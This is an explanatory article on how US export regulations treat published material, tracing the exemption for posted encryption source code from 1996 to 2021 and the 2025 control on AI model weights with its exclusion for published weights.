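# Publication exemptions in US export controls: encryption source code and open model weights

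## How US export rules treat published material

The United States controls the export of many civilian goods, computer programs and kinds of know-how that also have military or security uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Until 2002, BIS was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). A company often needs a license from BIS to send a controlled item abroad, but the EAR generally does not cover published material. A chemistry textbook, or a program that anyone can download from a public website, can usually be exported without a license, even where exporting the same content from a company's private files would require one.

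Two kinds of digital item have tested this principle. The first is the source code of encryption programs, which scramble data so that only the holder of a key can read it. The government refused to extend the principle to this code in 1996, then relaxed its position in stages from January 2000. The second is the weights of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the numbers that a model learns in training. BIS issued its first control on weights in January 2025 and excluded published weights from the start. It never enforced the control and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In both cases the legal result depends on whether the developer publishes. Such an exemption spares publishers some paperwork, and it may also give developers a reason to release a program or model that they would otherwise keep private.

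### Exports, releases and licenses

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so a programmer who emails a file to Berlin has exported it.

An export can also take place inside the country. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the EAR treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, if an engineer in Seattle on a work visa was born in Iran and is now a citizen of Canada, showing her controlled source code is an export to Canada. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, which reprints the rule on release, a release occurs if the engineer inspects the item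 in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or if a colleague explains it to her in conversation or in writing. However, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not one, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts.

Whether an export needs a license depends first on what the item is. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and each entry on it has a five-character export control classification number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category, the letter gives the type of item, and the last three digits identify the entry. In 5D002, the entry for encryption software, 5 means telecommunications and information security and D means software. In 4E091, the former entry for model weights, 4 means computers and E means technology. BIS thus classified encryption programs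 as software and model weights as technology, though both are distributed as files.

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item's code, the destination, the recipient and the use. Some codes require a license for a few countries and others for nearly all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires one for 5D002 items to every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. The requirement for 4E091 was worldwide, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a license. BIS can also notify a single company that it now needs a license for named exports, usually called an "is-informed" letter.

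### What "published" means

All of this applies only to items "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for items within BIS's jurisdiction. Two provisions together exclude published material from that jurisdiction.

Section 734.7 contains the definition. In the text of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So the public must be able to get the material, and the people who get it must be free to pass it on. A manual that a company hands to its customers under a confidentiality agreement is not published, however many customers there are. The section then gives examples of how publication can happen:

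- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website that the public can reach;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers, researchers or conference organizers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

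The rule introduces this list with "such as", so the routes are examples. Nearly all code and weights that count as published do so by the fourth route. The fifth lets an author send a paper to a foreign reviewer as "published" material before it is published.

An older version of the rule, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, covered books, periodicals and electronic media that were free or cost no more than their reproduction and distribution. The present text, which dates from June 2016, has no such price limit, so an expensive journal qualifies if anyone may buy it and share its contents.

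The definition has effect only through section 734.3(b)(3), which lists information and software that are not subject to the EAR. The list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, begins with published material. It also includes material from university catalog courses and patents, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. If a company decides to keep such results proprietary, they become subject to the regulations again. Exporters ordinarily apply the test themselves, without filing anything or waiting for a BIS decision, although BIS will give an advisory opinion to anyone who asks.

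Section 734.7 keeps two kinds of published material subject to the EAR. The first is encryption software classified under 5D002, unless it meets special conditions. The second is files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to use in making a firearm or its frame or receiver. A machine can act directly on either kind of file. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk falls under the encryption provisions. BIS wrote no similar provision for model weights.

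### Outside the regulations, or inside with permission

BIS can free published material from a license requirement in two ways. It can exclude the material from the EAR, as it does in section 734.3(b)(3). Or it can keep the material subject to the EAR and grant a license exception, a standing permission to export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. The two usually seem the same to exporters, who send the file without applying for a license in either case.

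Encryption source code illustrates the difference between a license exception and an exclusion from the EAR. Suppose a programmer in Ohio writes a program for encrypting files and posts its source code on a public website. From January 2000 to September 2016, such code could be exported under License Exception TSU ("Technology and Software Unrestricted"). Since then it has been outside the EAR, though in some cases only if the government is notified.

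In 2001 the programmer could post the code but, because of US embargoes, could not knowingly send it to a friend in Tehran without a license. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the rule that opened TSU to this code, states in its abstract that restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not change. Today BIS has no jurisdiction over the same email, but other agencies might. The Treasury Department runs its own sanctions under other statutes, which have their own exemption for "informational materials", so a file that is no longer subject to the EAR may still be subject to those sanctions.

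The same distinction applies to later transfers. Items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Under TSU, a Munich firm that downloaded the code and sent it to a customer in Damascus was therefore making a "reexport" and needed its own authorization, even if it had never dealt with anyone in the United States. Once the code is outside the EAR, the firm no longer needs that authorization.

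It also matters for what the firm builds. The EAR can cover foreign-made software if controlled US software makes up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or 10 percent for a few embargoed ones. Publicly available encryption source code that meets the conditions does not count toward that share, but using it does not exempt the finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, treats a program that incorporates open source code as a new item, which its maker must assess as a whole.

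An exporter who relies on an exception has to find its conditions, meet them and keep up with changes to them. An export that misses a condition is unauthorized. By contrast, Part 734 begins by stating that people have no obligations under the EAR, and can stop reading, if neither their item nor their activity is subject to it. The reference to activity matters because the EAR separately restricts what US persons may do in support of foreign missile, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. The Ohio programmer could therefore post the code freely and still break the rules by helping a missile program install it.

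Encryption source code still does not fit the scheme perfectly. Section 742.15(b) excludes publicly available code from the EAR, but if the cryptography is "non-standard", the exclusion depends on giving notice, a condition one would expect of a license exception.

### Source code, object code and weights

Source code is a program as people write it, in a language such as C or Python. A compiler turns it into object code, the form that a computer runs. Someone with the source code can see how the program works and change it. With only the object code, they can run the program, but recovering the source through reverse engineering is difficult. The EAR reflects this difference by treating the release of source code, but not object code, to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

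Model weights are long tables of numbers that tell a human reader very little. Someone who has the weights and the model's architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, can run the model on suitable chips. Getting those chips is much harder than meeting the requirements of an encryption program. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. A closed-weight model stays on machines that the developer controls, and customers send it questions and receive its answers.

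The difference in size between encryption source code and model weights matters less than it might seem. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes. That is too much to print in a book, as one can with source code, but it downloads in about twenty minutes over a gigabit connection.

Once any of these files is on a public site, everyone who downloads it can supply identical copies to others at almost no cost, and those copies stay up even if the developer takes the original page down. In 2011, BIS removed some publicly available encryption object code from the EAR, explaining that any end user can download such software once it is public. Visual Compliance's *publicly available mass market encryption software and other specified publicly available encryption* quotes this explanation. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce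 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers likewise lose control of model weights after publication. Under a licensing system, a known sender asks permission to supply a known recipient. After a public posting, there may be no such pair to regulate, so the main chance to control the file itself is before it is posted.

### Dates

The rules for encryption code changed through small amendments over a quarter of a century, while the control on model weights was introduced and withdrawn within two years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the weights rule as issued on January 15, 2025, and effective January 13, with compliance required by May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Enforcement officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were also told not to enforce it,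 according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it. No enforcement case tested the rule's exclusion for published weights.

The August 2026 entry concerns a policy outside export law. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a voluntary federal review of advanced models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption from this review covers open-weight models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

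| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | An executive order (November 15) and a rule (December 30) bring commercial encryption software under the EAR without the usual exemption for published software |
| January 2000 | BXA opens License Exception TSU to publicly available encryption source code (January 14) |
| October 2000 | BXA eases encryption exports to the European Union and eight other countries and revises its provisions on source code |
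| 2002 | BXA becomes BIS, which amends the encryption rules again (June 6) |
| 2011 | BIS takes some publicly available encryption object code outside the EAR (January 7) |
| 2016 | BIS rewrites the definition of "published" (June 3) and moves posted encryption source code from TSU to outside the EAR (September 20) |
| 2021 | BIS limits the notice requirement for posted source code to non-standard cryptography (March 29) |
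| January 2025 | BIS creates ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models and excludes published weights |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule containing 4E091 (May 13) |
| June 2026 | Commerce sends Anthropic an is-informed letter on foreign nationals' access to two closed models (June 12) |
| August 2026 | Reporters describe a voluntary White House model review that exempts US open-weight models |
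| November 2026 | BIS formally rescinds the January 2025 rule and deletes 4E091 (November 19) |

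## The exemption for posted encryption source code, 1996 to 2021

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption software as a munition. On November 15 of that year, President Clinton ordered these items transferred to the Commerce Department, except those designed for military use. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) carried out the order on December 30 with a rule in the Federal Register (1996), which put encryption software on the Commerce Control List under 5D002.

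The EAR did not cover published software, so the transfer could have ended controls on much encryption code. BXA prevented this by changing Part 734 in the same rule so that encryption software transferred from the munitions list stayed subject to the EAR "even when publicly available". BXA also denied this software the usual allowance for small amounts of US content in foreign products, so a German program with a few lines of American encryption code could need a US license for export to France.

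BXA justified this treatment by saying that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", as it would control an encryption machine, and not for any knowledge the software might convey. This reasoning is most plausible for object code. It is harder to apply to source code, because programmers read it as well as compile it. Lawsuits over whether source code is protected speech were already under way.

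Export law ordinarily gave companies a procedure for arguing that a control was pointless because foreigners already had equivalent products. Clinton's order also suspended that procedure for encryption, on the grounds that exports could do harm even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad, and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing classified information.

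### The same code in a book and on a disk

BXA left printed source code outside the EAR. An author could therefore mail a book of encryption source code to Moscow without a license, but needed one to include a disk of the same code with the book.

The functional argument explains some of this. A computer cannot run a book, so a reader who wants the program must first type in or scan the code. But that only takes labor, and less of it as scanners improve. BXA wrote that the administration was still considering whether to control printed code that a scanner could read, and reserved the option to do so. In a May 2000 letter in BXA's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule*, Bill Root wrote that the distinction "seems irrational", since the information is the same in both forms. A few weeks earlier, a federal appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

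### Posting in 1998

The ordinary definition of an export fits website posting poorly, because someone who posts a file does not send it anywhere in particular. BXA wrote a special definition for encryption software, under which a person exported it by making it available on a website, file server or electronic bulletin board that people abroad could reach, unless they took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

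BXA described precautions it would accept. The site had to check the address of every computer that requested the file and confirm that the computer was in the United States. It also had to warn the person requesting the file that export controls covered the software. That person then had to take some positive step to acknowledge that he or she understood this and could not export the file without a license. Anyone using a different method needed BXA's written approval.

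Suppose the programmer in Ohio has written a library for encrypting files, which is source code that other programmers can build into their own software. It uses a published algorithm with 128-bit keys, and she wants to give it away. In 1998 she could print it as a book or post it behind a screening system that admitted only people in the United States. To post it for the whole world, she needed a license for every destination except Canada.

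Licensing worked badly for public posting. BXA and other agencies reviewed each application case by case, and BXA told exporters to allow 40 days. The broadest kind of license, an "encryption licensing arrangement", could allow exports of unlimited quantities to most of the world. But the applicant had to name a sales territory and the classes of users, and BXA could require reports giving each user's name and address, which nobody can supply for anonymous downloads.

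The 1996 rule offered some easier routes, based largely on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. BXA could review mass-market programs with 40-bit keys in as little as seven days, but it would release them only as object code unless the exporter separately requested the source. For two years it also allowed 56-bit products from companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a feature that lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Those companies had to submit a business plan and renew their permission every six months. A free 128-bit library with no key recovery did not qualify for any of these routes.

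### The rule of January 14, 2000

The Clinton administration announced a new policy in September 1999, and BXA put it into effect the following January. BXA described three parts of the policy in the Federal Register: a technical review of encryption products before sale, simpler reporting after export, and government review of strong encryption going to foreign governments. Posted source code was exempt from nearly all of these requirements. BXA wrote that it did this partly to take account of "open source" development, in which programmers publish their code so that others can use and improve it.

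BXA did not restore the ordinary treatment of published software. It kept the code subject to the EAR and added a new paragraph, section 740.13(e), to License Exception TSU. An exporter who wanted to use the paragraph had to satisfy four conditions, which BXA set out in the Federal Register:

1. The item was encryption source code under 5D002 that would have counted as publicly available if it had been ordinary software.
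2. No express agreement required people to pay a license fee or royalty for commercially producing or selling products developed with the code.
3. By the time of export, the exporter had sent BXA either the internet address of the code or a copy of it, with a second copy of the notice to the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator", a contact at the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts US electronic intelligence.
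4. The exporter did not knowingly send the code, or products developed with it, to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

The royalty condition could have caused trouble for open source projects, since most open source licenses rely on copyright. BXA therefore added that copyright, patent or trademark protection would not by itself count as an agreement to pay. An author could keep the copyright and attach terms to the code, as long as those terms did not include payment for commercial products.

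A programmer could email the notice and upload the file a minute later, because BXA did not review the code or have to approve the posting. Only the initial export required notice, so neither the programmer nor the people who downloaded the code had to notify BXA of its later use.

The condition about the seven countries created a problem for people who posted code publicly. Under the EAR, a person can "know" something by being aware that it is highly probable, and anyone who posts a popular program online can guess that somebody in Iran will download it. BXA therefore provided that posting code where anyone could download it would not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export or raise the "red flags" that oblige an exporter to find out more about a customer. This protection applied only to open posting, not to a file the author emailed to a known person.

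Two other burdens from 1996 also ended. People who posted code no longer had to screen downloads, and they could help foreigners working with the code, whereas the 1996 rule had restricted giving technical assistance to people developing encryption abroad. This mattered for open source projects, whose contributors often live in different countries and spend much of their time answering each other's questions.

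Foreign companies that built products with the code also did not have to submit them to BXA for review or classification. The products could still be subject to the EAR, however, and nobody could knowingly send them to the seven countries. A Swedish company that built the Ohio library into a backup program could sell the program in Brazil without BXA reviewing it, but could not sell it in Cuba.

To post her library in February 2000, the programmer would email its address to BXA and the coordinator, then put the source code online. BXA estimated that this would take five minutes. Her position was less clear if she also wanted to offer a compiled version, because the new paragraph mentioned only source code.

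### Royalties, private code and retail products

A different permission, License Exception ENC ("Encryption Commodities and Software"), covered most commercial encryption, including some source code that did not qualify for TSU. The table compares the treatment of posted code in January 2000 with that of the most closely related items. None of these permissions allowed knowing exports to the seven countries.

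| Item | Exception | Review by BXA before export | Who could receive it | Notice and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code with no royalty agreement | TSU | No | Any user | Address or copy of the code |
| Public source code with a royalty agreement | ENC | No | Any user | Address or copy of the code, and reports on foreign products developed for sale |
| Unpublished source code | ENC | Yes | Non-government users | Reports on foreign products developed for sale |
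| Retail products | ENC | Yes | Any user, including governments | Regular reports, except on sales to individuals |

Authors sent the same notice when they posted their code, whether or not they charged royalties. If a foreign manufacturer later used the code to develop a product for sale, an author who charged royalties also had to give BXA the manufacturer's name and address and a technical description of the product, excluding trade secrets. This did not apply if the manufacturer had only compiled the code or bundled it with something else. The requirements probably differed because an author who collects royalties has a contract with the manufacturer and can get this information, while one who gives code away usually doesn't know who is using it.

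Limits on unpublished source code were much tighter. The owner had to submit it for review and could generally export it 30 days after BXA received a complete request, but only to users outside government. If the owner offered it for download, the site had to block foreign government addresses. If the code provided an "open cryptographic interface", which lets customers add their own encryption, the owner also had to apply for a license in most cases, a requirement that did not apply to posted source code.

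Retail products could also go to foreign governments once BXA had reviewed them. To qualify, a product had to be generally available to the public, work without much support from the seller, and have encryption that users could not easily change. Posted source code needed only an email, even though any competent programmer could change it.

This makes more sense as a judgment about what BXA could usefully control than as a judgment only about how dangerous the item's capabilities are. A company selling a product can wait for a review and report its customers, but an author who posts code has no customers to report, and a review after posting would come too late.

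### What companies objected to

BXA invited comments on the January rule until May 15, 2000, and its file contains 19. Vera Murray, who managed encryption exports at IBM, called the rule a "real breakthrough" and was pleased with most of it. But she counted 12 groups of products, each with its own rules, and doubted BXA's estimates of the paperwork.

Murray wrote that five minutes might be enough to send a notice about source code, but that IBM would first spend one to two hours explaining the rule to its developers and deciding whether it applied. The developers would then need an hour's refresher course every year. She estimated IBM's twice-yearly reports on other encryption products at more than 1,000 hours each, compared with BXA's estimate of four. These figures come from one large company that had a reason to make them high, but they suggest that the exemption involved much less work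 than the rest of the encryption rules. BXA still estimated five minutes for the notice in October 2000 and again in 2002.

Mercantec, a small company that sold software for online stores, said that tracking and reporting its exports under the previous arrangement had cost about $20 per copy sold. It feared that the new reports would be just as unmanageable, because it sold through distributors and internet providers and often did not deal with the final customer.

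IBM also questioned the use of License Exception TSU. Murray argued that publicly available source code should fall outside the EAR, like other published software. Keeping it under the EAR with an exception was "confusing", because exporters now faced two different authorizations for the same way of distributing software. Root similarly could not see why BXA excluded the seven countries, since "publicly available" means that nobody can control where an item goes. BXA had already partly conceded this by providing that people who posted code did not "know" about downloads from those countries.

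The most practical complaint was about compiled programs. Sun Microsystems wrote that it seemed redundant to review an executable program when anyone could already have the source code. Hewlett-Packard (HP) found that the EAR did not mention such programs, and asked BXA to treat them like the source, since any person who downloads the source "may compile and execute it". The rule gave some support to Sun's more cautious reading, that compiled programs needed review, because BXA had listed products distributed through free downloads among the retail products that needed it.

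HP also wanted BXA to release, without any review, programs for managing computer networks remotely. It pointed out that the leading product of this kind was OpenSSH. OpenSSH was open source, so it already qualified for TSU without the review that HP's own products had to go through.

### Free compiled programs, October 2000

BXA revised its encryption rules on October 19, 2000. According to its summary in the Federal Register (2000), commenters found the January rule too complex. They wanted BXA to reduce or eliminate reporting, match any relaxation in Europe, and restore the allowance for small amounts of US content in encryption products. BXA also addressed compiled open source programs, which were not among the themes it listed.

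BXA added object code to section 740.13(e). Object code compiled from source code that qualified for TSU could now also be exported under TSU, provided that the programmer charged no more than "reasonable and customary fees for reproduction and distribution". BXA also extended the provision about knowledge to object code, so people posting a compiled program no longer had to consider who might download it.

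BXA described this as a clarification and said that it intended to release free public software, such as "freeware", from control. That reason was narrower than HP's, which was that anyone with the source can make the program, whatever the compiled copy costs. Under BXA's rule, a programmer who charged for the compiled copy had to use License Exception ENC instead, although this too allowed publicly available code to be exported on notice and without review.

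The programmer in Ohio could therefore add a free compiled version to her site at the end of October 2000 without sending it for review. She had already given notice of the source code, and the same paragraph now covered the compiled version too.

### Royalty-bearing code, June 2002

Under the 2000 rules, an author had to work out whether her license terms amounted to a royalty agreement before she knew which exception to use. The agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed this step on June 6, 2002. Its *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) moved all publicly available encryption source code into TSU, "regardless of whether a fee or royalty is charged" for commercial products that use it.

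The stated reason for the change was simplification, and that description fits. Royalty-bearing code could already be exported with notice and without review, so the main practical gain was that exporters no longer had to file the reports on foreign products. The rule also settled that source code had to be obtainable by the public to count as "publicly available", but that its author could still charge royalties on commercial products built with it.

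BIS also rewrote the condition for object code. The condition no longer expressly barred a fee, and instead required that the object code itself qualify as publicly available. The change was smaller than it seems, because the definition of "published" kept its old price limit.

The 2002 rule also stated that a closed product does not qualify for the exemption just because it contains posted code, a limit that BIS's guidance page still describes. The maker of such a product had to use License Exception ENC or another permission. Otherwise, anyone could have avoided review by adding a little open source code to a closed program.

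Suppose the programmer posts a new version in 2003, and this time asks companies to pay her 2 percent of their revenue from any product that contains it. Three years earlier, that would have put her under ENC, but in 2003 she uses TSU. She must email BIS and the coordinator the code's address or a copy of it by the time she posts it. She can post a free compiled version next to it. No one has to review either file or report which foreign companies are using them, but she still cannot knowingly send them to any of the seven countries.

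### Compiled code leaves the EAR, January 2011

Earlier changes had left the code subject to the EAR. On January 7, 2011, BIS removed object code from the EAR if its source code was public and met the conditions of TSU. It also removed mass-market encryption programs, such as free phone apps, once their makers had completed the required classification steps and made the programs publicly available.

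In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for giving up jurisdiction over such software. Far more encryption software was publicly available than in the mid-1990s, when the government had decided to keep control of it. No rule stopped people from making these programs public. Since posting a program did not establish knowledge of a prohibited export, a person who posted one for anonymous download was not violating the EAR even if somebody in an embargoed country downloaded it. BIS concluded that giving up jurisdiction would have "no effect on export control policy" and would remove any remaining doubt among exporters about whether they were breaking the law.

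This was close to the argument that Clinton's order had ruled out in 1996. The order concerned comparable foreign products, while BIS was now considering copies of the same program, which is an easier case. But both raised the question of whether a control is worth keeping when the people it is aimed at can get what they want anyway. By 2011, BIS treated that availability as decisive for compiled code.

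BIS did not apply the argument to source code, so the 2011 rule left a program's object code outside the EAR but kept its source code inside, under TSU. BIS's reasons seem to fit source code equally well. Anyone could download posted source code too, and the provision on knowledge had protected the people who posted it since January 2000. If anything, the functional argument of 1996 would suggest the reverse, because object code is the form that encrypts data.

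Keeping the source code under the regulations did preserve the notice requirement. By then, BIS had also specified what an author had to do when the code changed. If she had given BIS and the coordinator an internet address, she could update the code there as often as she liked and had to notify them again only if the address changed. If she had sent copies of the code instead, she had to send new ones every time she changed how the encryption worked. For a project with frequent updates, sending the address was plainly better.

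The object code stopped being subject to the EAR only if the source code met the conditions of TSU, which included this notice. If an author forgot to send the email, both files remained subject to the EAR.

In 2012, the programmer emailed the address of her source code to BIS and the coordinator and posted both versions. She didn't have to send anything when she corrected a bug the following week, but she had to send the new address when she moved the project to a different website in the autumn. The list of countries to which she could not knowingly export the source code had shrunk to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Under the EAR alone, she could email the compiled program to someone in Tehran, but she needed a license to attach the source code.

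### Source code follows, September 2016

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this mismatch on September 20, 2016. It moved the provision on posted source code from section 740.13(e), part of License Exception TSU, to section 742.15(b), where it is now written as an exclusion from the EAR. According to BIS guidance, notices sent under TSU before September 2016 remain valid, so projects that had already given notice did not have to do so again.

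The conditions barely changed. The code still had to be publicly available, the author still had to tell BIS and the coordinator where it was, and she could still charge royalties on commercial products. But the code was now outside the regulations, and the exception was removed, along with its ban on knowingly sending the code to certain countries.

The exclusion thus depended on an email to BIS, which did not need to reply. If two identical libraries were on the same website and only one author had emailed BIS, the other author's library remained controlled under 5D002.

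### Notice only for non-standard cryptography, March 2021

On March 29, 2021, BIS removed the notice requirement for most posted code. Under section 742.15(b) of the EAR, an author has to give notice only if the source code provides or performs "non-standard cryptography". All other encryption source code is now outside the EAR as soon as it is public, like ordinary published software.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other open source projects, quotes the definition in its guide *Non-Standard Cryptography*. Cryptography is non-standard if it involves "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes algorithms and protocols that have not been adopted or approved by a recognized international standards body, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force or the International Organization for Standardization, and "have not otherwise been published". An algorithm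 does not need such a body's approval if its inventor has published it in another way, for example in a journal.

The Linux Foundation concludes that open source projects will rarely contain non-standard cryptography, because posting the source code publishes the method, which then no longer meets the definition. The foundation still advises anyone who uses non-standard cryptography to ask a lawyer, and it has sent notices for many of its own projects.

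Its reading follows the words of the definition but leaves the notice requirement with almost nothing to apply to. Section 742.15(b) covers only source code that is already publicly available, so if posting the code were always enough to make the cryptography standard, no posted code would need notice, and BIS would have had no reason to keep the requirement. BIS may have meant that an author has to publish the method separately, in a paper or a specification, before the code that uses it counts as standard. Someone who has invented a cipher and described it only in the code would be safer sending the email, which takes very little effort.

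Exporters who rely on BIS's guidance page could easily miss the 2021 change. The page states that publicly available source code is outside the EAR "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent", without mentioning that most code no longer needs a notification. It says the same about object code. The regulation binds exporters, and it limits the notification requirement to non-standard cryptography.

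If the programmer in Ohio posts her library in 2026, she doesn't have to notify anyone, because it uses a published algorithm. She can upload the source code and the compiled version and move them to another site at any time. If she replaces the algorithm with a secret one of her own design, she should email the source code's web address to BIS and the NSA before relying on the exclusion, and email them again if the address changes.

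## The 2025 exclusion of published model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first US export control on model weights and excluded published weights in the same rule. Published weights therefore never had to be brought back outside the EAR, a process that took two decades for posted encryption source code. The bureau released the rule in the last full week of the Biden administration.

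Most of the rule dealt with advanced AI chips, requiring a license to send them anywhere in the world. The part on model weights consisted of one new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, and a few supporting provisions. The entry excluded published weights and also some unpublished models, depending on what other developers had published.

### Weights covered by ECCN 4E091

The entry's heading covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are the model's weights, and operations are the arithmetic steps in training. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

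A technical note to the entry explained how to count training operations. In its example, each weight needs two operations when the model processes an item of data and four more when training adjusts the weights, so the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of items. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model that has 500 billion weights and uses all of them on each of 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the number of weights brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

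The count included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. It excluded data collection and preparation.

BIS chose the threshold to cover the next generation of models. It reasoned that weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and that foreign developers had similar models, so controlling those weights would not work. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model met the entry's criteria.

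### Licenses and License Exception AIA

A company needed a license to send 4E091 weights to any other country, or to transfer them between parties within a foreign country. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside these 19 places: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.

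BIS's introduction to the rule is inconsistent on this point. One passage applies the presumption of denial to every application, while a later one gives the listed countries a presumption of approval. The regulation, which takes precedence, set a presumption of denial only for recipients headquartered outside those countries.

Companies from the listed countries often did not need to apply for a license, because they could receive weights under a new exception, License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization"). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy of the exception's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A company could receive weights in a listed country if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in listed countries. It could also receive weights at its sites in most other countries, but not in Macau or countries under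 a US arms embargo, including China.

The license requirement therefore depended mainly on where a company was based. A British bank could have received 4E091 weights at its São Paulo office without a license, but a Brazilian bank's London office would have needed one and could expect a refusal.

For sites outside the listed countries, the exception also required secure storage. The facility had to meet demanding federal cybersecurity standards, keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, and vet staff who could enter unescorted. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any channel with access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a channel within six months, the facility could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

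These terms suited US developers that wanted to run closed models near their foreign customers. An American company could keep its weights in its own data center in Singapore if the site was secure enough. Its customers did not need a license to query the model, because BIS placed no new restrictions on remote use.

BIS also relaxed the deemed export rule for 4E091 weights by waiving the license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed countries. An American developer could therefore let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff work with the weights in California without a license, but the waiver did not cover a visiting researcher from a Chinese university.

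### Weights trained in other countries

BIS also added a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made items because of the US technology behind them. The rule covered weights trained abroad, even if no American had worked on them, when they met the 4E091 criteria and their developer had produced them with advanced chips or computers that were themselves subject to the EAR. BIS had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using such chips.

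A company in São Paulo that trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on such chips would have needed a US license to send the weights to a customer in Buenos Aires, or even to another company in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model or quantizing it (storing its weights with less precision to save space) would not have removed this requirement.

If the company had posted the weights publicly instead, it would not have needed a license, because the exclusion for published weights applied to foreign models too.

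### Published weights

The first note to the entry excluded weights that "have been 'published'" as section 734.7 defines the term. This largely restated the principle that published technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS wrote that it was following its "general practice", and it added no conditions like those it had attached to encryption code. A developer did not have to email BIS before posting weights or avoid sending the published file to particular countries.

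The exclusion also had no upper limit on training compute, so a published model trained with 10^28 operations would have been excluded from the controls, just like one trained with 10^26. However, BIS concluded only that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now", and it said the government would keep monitoring those risks.

The exclusion covered weights only once they were published. A developer that planned to publish a model in June could not assume that the exclusion covered a copy it sent to a contractor in Brazil in May.

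### The moving threshold

A second note to the entry also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published model. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this allowed the threshold to "float upwards" as developers published more advanced models. BIS said the note would reduce the burden on developers of closed models, and argued that nobody would have reason to steal such a model when a better one was available to everyone.

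Many readers would expect the threshold to follow the amount of compute that went into the most heavily trained published model. The actual test was more complicated. An official or exporter applying it would have needed to take these steps:

1. Find the most advanced published model, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of what models can do.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods.
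3. Compare that number with the operations used to train the closed model. If the closed model used fewer, 4E091 did not cover it.

The second step made the threshold depend on what a model of that quality should cost to train, whatever its developer had actually spent.

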